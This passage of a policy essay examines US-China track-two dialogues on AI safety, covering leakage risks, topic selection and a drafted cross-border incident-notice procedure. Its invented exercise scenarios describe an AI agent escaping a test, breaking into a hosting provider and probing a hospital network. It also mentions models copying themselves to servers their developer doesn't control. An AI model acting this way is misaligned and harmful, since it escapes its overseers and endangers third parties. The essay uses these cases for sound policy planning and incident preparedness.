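Companies now hold the most valuable knowledge, which makes it harder to find the right participants for a dialogue. Mikhail Millionshchikov and his Soviet colleagues worked for state institutions, but a private developer's staff are usually the first to learn what a new frontier AI model can do, and they may not be free to tell other participants, such as retired generals. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that developers may not want employees to attend, in case they reveal what the company has achieved.

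A rival may also assume that a company scientist speaks for the state. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. The assumption isn't unreasonable, since the US government has awarded military AI contracts to Google and three other developers.

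Contact between experts is in one respect much easier in AI than it was for Pugwash's scientists, who had few other places to meet. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. On AI safety, Chinese researchers overtook British ones as the Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors in 2017. A dialogue that covers only published research therefore adds less than Pugwash could in 1964.

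The pace of change in AI is a clear disadvantage for track-two work. CSCAP's specialists spent more than two years defining preventive diplomacy, and the subject was the same when they finished. AI policy, however, had changed before *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) appeared. The paper compares American and Chinese documents on AI, collected in April 2024, to see where the two countries agreed. Of the 189 American passages analysed, 161 came from executive-branch documents, above all President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, five months before the conference at which the paper appeared. China's rules were changing too. A draft safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and a later draft left this out.

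Informal measures suit a fast-moving subject better than treaties do, because governments can revise or drop them easily. However, Patell and Guest describe two reasons why a promise of restraint may not last. A country that gains far more power through AI may stop caring about consequences that restrain it now, and new leaders may want different things from the ones who made the promise. Their argument concerns AI much more powerful than today's, which may never give any country such an advantage. But it suggests that an expert's truthful report of a government's aims could go out of date faster than such reports did with nuclear weapons.

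Verification is harder as well. Developers publish system cards, documents that describe a model's uses, limits and test results, but outsiders often can't check them. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues note in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that rivals may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what a model can do. Methods for proving how much computing power a developer used are at an early stage. Inspectors in a data centre might also learn about its hardware and security while checking something else.

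Bucknall and colleagues suggest that inspectors could partly avoid this problem by confirming specific claims instead of discovering new facts. An inspector who asks what data a company used to train a model may learn a great deal, while one who checks whether the company used a particular data set needs to learn only yes or no. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what countries could learn by letting them fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The seismologists at Semipalatinsk also developed their methods before the two governments had agreed on a ban. AI researchers could likewise develop methods before governments reach an agreement, and this may be the closest parallel between the two periods.

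Organisers seem to have about as much access to decision-makers in Beijing as they had in earlier dialogues, but somewhat less in Washington since the Treasury took the lead. They also need access to the executives who run the leading AI developers.

Chinese participants appear to be about as independent of their government as Soviet participants were. The China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025, includes two agencies with direct government ties, according to the essay in China Focus. But foreigners can now check a Chinese participant's statements against far more material than American scientists had when they met Millionshchikov. Siddiqui and colleagues found 30 relevant Chinese documents, 13 of them from companies.

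### What a conversation could give away

Talks on AI safety could themselves pass on valuable information. Guest and Williams distinguish two risks. Proliferation means spreading knowledge that helps a rival build systems with more offensive or dual-use abilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks. Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable its country's systems already are.

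Nuclear safety technology was easier to share with a rival than AI safety technology is. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. Improving these devices also does not make a weapon more powerful.

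Some AI safety techniques also improve the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they prefer. This makes the model easier to control, but also more useful to anyone who wants to sell it or use it as a weapon. Even testing methods can help a rival. Testers use instructions such as "think step by step" to find out the most a language model can do. That instruction greatly improves performance on many tasks, and developers have built it into some products.

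Disclosure can happen through a hint. If a participant mentions that a company has begun testing whether its models can help with bioweapons, listeners may infer, rightly or wrongly, that the models are close to being able to do so. A rival could then prepare a defence, look for a weakness or act more boldly because it is less uncertain. It is unclear whether disclosure would also speed up a race between developers. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which disclosure makes the race more dangerous and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. They have limited confidence in both because each treats developers as coherent, calculating actors.

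If dialogues are useful because they carry information, an unguarded remark from a well-informed participant is worth more than a prepared statement, but a government may call the same remark a leak. This dilemma is sharper for AI than for most earlier subjects. Hu Side's briefing on the modernisation of China's nuclear arsenal gave Americans a better understanding of a force they already knew existed, whereas a similar briefing by a company researcher on an unreleased model might help the listeners build a similar one.

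Both studies base their arguments on how the techniques work and don't measure how much has leaked from dialogues. A careful meeting probably adds little risk compared with what developers reveal in published papers and at conferences. The risk would rise quickly if participants tried to impress one another with unpublished results.

### Choosing topics

Guest and Williams put a topic on their lower-risk list if participants can discuss it usefully without non-public information about technical details or anyone's capabilities. For measures against proliferation, they also require that knowing about a measure doesn't help anyone evade it. Norms about which research to publish meet this requirement, but details of how a company guards its model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) don't.

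Guest and Williams also distinguish two kinds of safety test. Some look for offensive abilities, such as knowledge of how to build a bioweapon, and others for evasive ones, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. Testers often have to coax a model into showing the ability they are looking for, so sharing methods for testing offensive abilities could teach a rival how to bring out those abilities in its own model. It is harder to see how a rival would use a model that escapes everyone's control. They therefore include technical details of tests for evasive abilities on their list, though they warn that some of these methods could also help developers build better autonomous agents.

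Siddiqui and colleagues asked instead whether the two countries already understand a topic in the same way. They coded 430 passages from 44 government and company documents. They called overlap strong if most or all of the material on a topic agreed, moderate if it showed some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence showed different understandings or emphases. Two of them judged each case separately and then settled their disagreements, but they didn't formally measure how often they had agreed.

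Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways technical cooperation could go wrong. It could advance the most capable AI everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information such as weaknesses in a power grid, or give a partner a chance to commit sabotage. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

| Study | Topics that do best | Topics that do worse |
|---|---|---|
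| Guest and Williams | Lessons from regulation, red lines, routes to catastrophe, safety methods that don't improve performance | Tests for offensive abilities, security of model weights |
| Siddiqui and colleagues | Transparency to users, reliability, using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups | Privacy, risk assessments, information disclosure, liability |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Methods of verification, shared protocols | Shared infrastructure, evaluations |

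The three studies are less independent of one another than they might seem, because Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a lead author of two and advised on the third. All three are better at identifying topics that are safe to discuss or easy to agree on than topics that are important. Siddiqui and colleagues say that common ground doesn't show where dialogue would be most valuable. For example, two governments that both want reliable products may have little need to discuss reliability.

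Similar wording can also hide a disagreement. A Chinese state-linked institute tests whether models will provide information about hazardous chemicals, and it originally classified those tests under illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. American testing for chemical weapons sounds similar, but Biden's order was concerned with whether AI makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search does. Experts from the two countries could agree to "test for chemical risks" and then run quite different tests.

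Siddiqui and colleagues' most practical suggestion is to match topics to channels. They would leave tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep models from terrorists mainly to official talks. Standards bodies would handle the reliability of commercial products, and an industry group would handle labels for AI-generated content. Track-two meetings would take newer ideas, such as registering models above a certain level of computing power. This division fits the leakage problem well because officials, unlike professors, can decide to disclose a secret.

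### What became of the 2023 workshop's ideas

Much of this agenda dates back at least to a 2023 workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California's Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society looked for confidence-building measures for general-purpose AI. They settled on crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards, labels showing where content came from, joint adversarial testing of models, table-top exercises, and shared data sets and evaluations.

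The workshop proceedings by Shoker and colleagues list no contributors from Chinese organisations. The workshop was therefore preparation for talks between rivals and couldn't show what the other side would accept. Participants thought access to shared data might persuade some countries to accept monitoring, but doubted it would persuade the United States or China, which already have plenty of data.

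Washington and Beijing have since taken up the hotline and incident-sharing ideas in outline, through the channel they agreed on in September 2026. Governments have adopted several of the other ideas at home or among allies. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024. The European Union's AI Act and Chinese legal drafts both cover the labelling of AI-generated content. A Chinese standard calls for companies to test their systems against attack, and Biden's order directed agencies to write guidelines for similar tests.

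These domestic rules may make AI safer, but they do little to reassure a rival that can't see whether companies follow them. Institutes still seem to run most of the table-top exercises involving both countries.

It is hard to credit the workshop with any of this, because its participants were building on an earlier proposal for sharing military incidents involving autonomous systems, and companies were already publishing system cards. The most useful part of the proceedings today may be the list of problems the participants couldn't solve, all of which the governments' new channel will face: what should count as an incident, why anyone would report one, and how to make reports accurate while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

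### Drafting an incident notice

An American and a Chinese institute could work on the first of these problems and part of the third, for example by drafting a procedure for the channel that either government could adopt.

They would start by defining an incident, perhaps as an event in which an AI system, or someone using one, causes or nearly causes harm outside the developer's control, with effects that could cross a border. The 2023 participants distinguished dangerous new behaviour by a model from large-scale misuse of it by people. An incident form should keep these apart, because engineers need to hear about dangerous new behaviour, while the police may need to hear about misuse.

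Next come severity levels. An invented scheme might have three.

| Level | Example | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI agent breaks the rules of a test but harms nobody outside the company | Both sides receive an anonymous summary twice a year |
| 2 | An agent breaks into another company in the same country | Technical contacts, within three days |
| 3 | The activity reaches the other country or could look like an attack by a government | Government duty officers, within an hour |

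The threshold for an urgent notice has to balance missed incidents against false alarms. Suppose developers in one country record 1,000 anomalies a year, of which five are serious for the other country. A broad rule catches four of the five but also flags 2% of the harmless cases, or about 20, so only one notice in six concerns a serious anomaly. A narrower rule catches three and flags 0.2% of the harmless cases, or about two, so three notices in five concern serious anomalies. The narrower rule misses one additional serious anomaly, but duty officers are more likely to act on the notices they get. Experts can't choose between these rules on technical grounds alone, but they can show officials the likely consequences of each.

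The form should be short. It would give the time, the systems affected, whether the activity is continuing, whether a person ordered it, which network addresses to block and whom to call. It would leave out the model's design and training data. It should also have a box where the sender can say that it is withholding something, such as an unpatched software flaw, so that the recipient doesn't mistake caution for deception.

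Senders would need to sign their notices digitally, because a forged notice could start the crisis the channel is meant to prevent. In March 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender, and AI has made such forgeries easier to produce.

The institutes would then test the draft, first by having the American and Chinese teams separately grade 20 invented incidents. Teams choosing at random among three levels would agree on about seven, so agreement on only ten would mean the definition needs more work. Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap in how the two countries approach information disclosure, which is a reason to expect disagreement here.

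They would then play a full scenario. An American company's agent leaves a test, breaks into a hosting provider and starts probing a hospital network in Shanghai. The Chinese team sees only hostile traffic from American addresses. The American team has to find out what happened, complete the form and send it, while someone times each step. In a second round the company refuses to share its records, and in a third the first notice turns out to be wrong.

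The third round matters because people tend to trust a machine's first reading. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people after its combat system identified the aircraft as military. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged that it was civilian, but he trusted the other ship's system more than his own judgment and kept quiet. Participants should practise correcting a notice as well as sending one.

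All of this would produce a few pages that officials could use, in line with Christian Ruhl's idea of a diplomatic subsidy. The remaining steps belong to companies and governments:

- **Authorising disclosure.** A company has to tell its own government, which then has to decide whether to warn a rival. Either may have good reasons to refuse.
- **Verifying the notice.** The recipient can confirm what happened on its own networks, but the evidence of what caused it is in the developer's records. Independent audits might eventually help.
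- **Responding.** Only the company can shut the agent down, and only the recipient's government can decide not to retaliate.

An institute also cannot make officials answer a hotline call. During the crisis over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from the US Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin. One researcher attributed this to people in the Chinese system trying to avoid being blamed for a mistake or carrying bad news to their superiors. An exercise could reveal that problem, but only those superiors could promise to protect an officer who answers.

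### The case against these talks

Some Americans suspect that China discusses AI safety mainly to get relief from export controls. China's request for relief at the 2024 Geneva talks is good evidence for this. Guest and Williams also report that some American policymakers complain that Washington has to make concessions just to get a dialogue. Chips are one of the few parts of AI development that a government can track and restrict, whereas software spreads easily. If the United States traded access to chips for talks, it could therefore give up leverage for nothing.

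China has less room to bargain for chips in track-two talks, because professors can't lift export controls and organisers can leave chips off the agenda. If the Chinese participants raise the subject anyway, the Americans learn what Beijing wants before officials have to bargain over it. China can still ask for chips later, when officials consider what the experts have drafted, and the official AI talks now run alongside trade talks. The best protection is probably to choose measures that both sides want for their own sake. For example, a government that refused to receive warnings about runaway AI agents until it got more chips would mostly hurt itself.

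A second objection is that Chinese institutes with ties to the state will repeat official positions. Even an honest expert from such an institute may know nothing about the military's AI programmes, and the host will have chosen participants unlikely to cause embarrassment. Americans could then return from years of friendly meetings wrongly believing that the two countries share a view of the danger.

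That objection is largely right about claims of intention, but it is weaker against technical drafting. If an institute that works for a ministry accepts a definition of an incident, Americans learn that the ministry might accept it too, even if they don't learn what the institute's expert privately thinks. Many technical claims also don't depend on trust, because outsiders can run the same test on a publicly available model. Organisers should also invite engineers from Chinese companies, though they answer to their own employers and regulators.

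The criticism also applies to the American side, where participants may be too far from power. Writing in China Focus, Yaqi Li describes two largely separate professional worlds in Washington. Private foundations that care about AI safety pay for people in one to attend dialogues. People in the other brief congressional committees, and their think tanks depend on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry. If this is right, a dialogue could produce an excellent procedure that officials never read, or that they dismiss as the work of people who always favour cooperation with China.

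Li gives no figures, and the division can't be complete, since Colin Kahl and Jack Shanahan both held senior Pentagon posts. But Kahl's influence depended on an administration that has left office. Organisers could invite some of the people who now brief Congress, including some who distrust the dialogues, as Kaye advised for other regions.

Li would also give dialogues a designated contact at each country's standards body. That seems easy and sensible, though having a contact doesn't ensure that anyone will adopt the documents a dialogue sends. His example of dialogue experts moving into government is Jade Leung, who went from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI to a technical post at Britain's AI safety institute. He doesn't name an American who has done the same.

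The last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that governments may not be able to carry out a proposal even if their officials like it. Participants in the 2023 workshop worried that policymakers didn't know what AI companies in their own countries could do, which would make it hard to reassure anyone abroad. No American agency is clearly responsible for the problem. An incident channel also needs trained staff at all hours, and a channel without them could be worse than none, because each side might take the other's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

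Institutes can reduce the work by writing the form, training the first officers and running exercises that expose gaps. Governments could also build on the computer emergency response teams many countries already have for cyberattacks. But the staff need funding and the authority to contact a minister at any hour. If neither government will provide these, more dialogue would achieve little, and a funder would do better to support work that companies can adopt on their own.

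### Three designs

One option is a network like CSCAP, with a committee in each country. It would include places such as Singapore, India and Europe, which could also suffer from a runaway AI system, and it could survive the withdrawal of any one funder. A broad group can sometimes agree quickly. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed a statement on research priorities for AI safety after a conference hosted by Singapore's government, but such priorities don't bind any government. CSCAP was slow and mostly avoided the most dangerous subjects. In a network, more people would also hear any unpublished result that a participant mentioned, and national committees have no obvious place for companies that operate worldwide.

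A bilateral series is better suited to detailed work. Two institutes can choose participants to suit one problem, run a confidential exercise and take the resulting draft to officials they already know. But a series can end suddenly, as the Pentagon-funded nuclear dialogue did, and a group of former officials may write a procedure that engineers find unworkable.

The third design is a scientists' forum that includes companies. Its members would include the people who detect incidents, and they could adopt some measures without waiting for a treaty. At the Seoul summit in 2024, the Chinese government didn't join the governments' statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the companies' safety commitments. In a separate Chinese initiative that year, 17 companies signed voluntary commitments on AI security. But this design has the greatest risk of leaks, and companies will favour definitions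 that spare them embarrassment. Scientists and engineers may also know few of the officials who would have to answer an urgent call.

| Design | Speed | Access to officials | Technical knowledge | Risk of leaks | Best use in the incident procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSCAP-like network | Slow | Broad but cautious | Uneven | Moderate, because many people attend | Extending an agreed procedure to other countries |
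| Bilateral series | Fairly fast | Potentially strong | Limited unless companies attend | Lowest, if the agenda is narrow | Drafting the form and running exercises |
| Scientists' forum with companies | Fast on technical points | Weak on security | Strongest | Highest | Defining incidents and testing whether companies could comply |

These ratings are judgements from a few cases, since nobody has run the three designs on the same problem. For incident notification, a funder who could pay for only one should probably choose a bilateral series and invite company engineers to the sessions on definitions and records. Those sessions could use invented incidents and ones the press has already reported, so the engineers wouldn't need to discuss unreleased models. The series should have more than one funder and a commitment of several years, because the definition will need revising as AI systems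 change. If the two governments write a workable procedure themselves, the scientists' forum would become the better investment, since companies would still have to detect the incidents and decide to report them.
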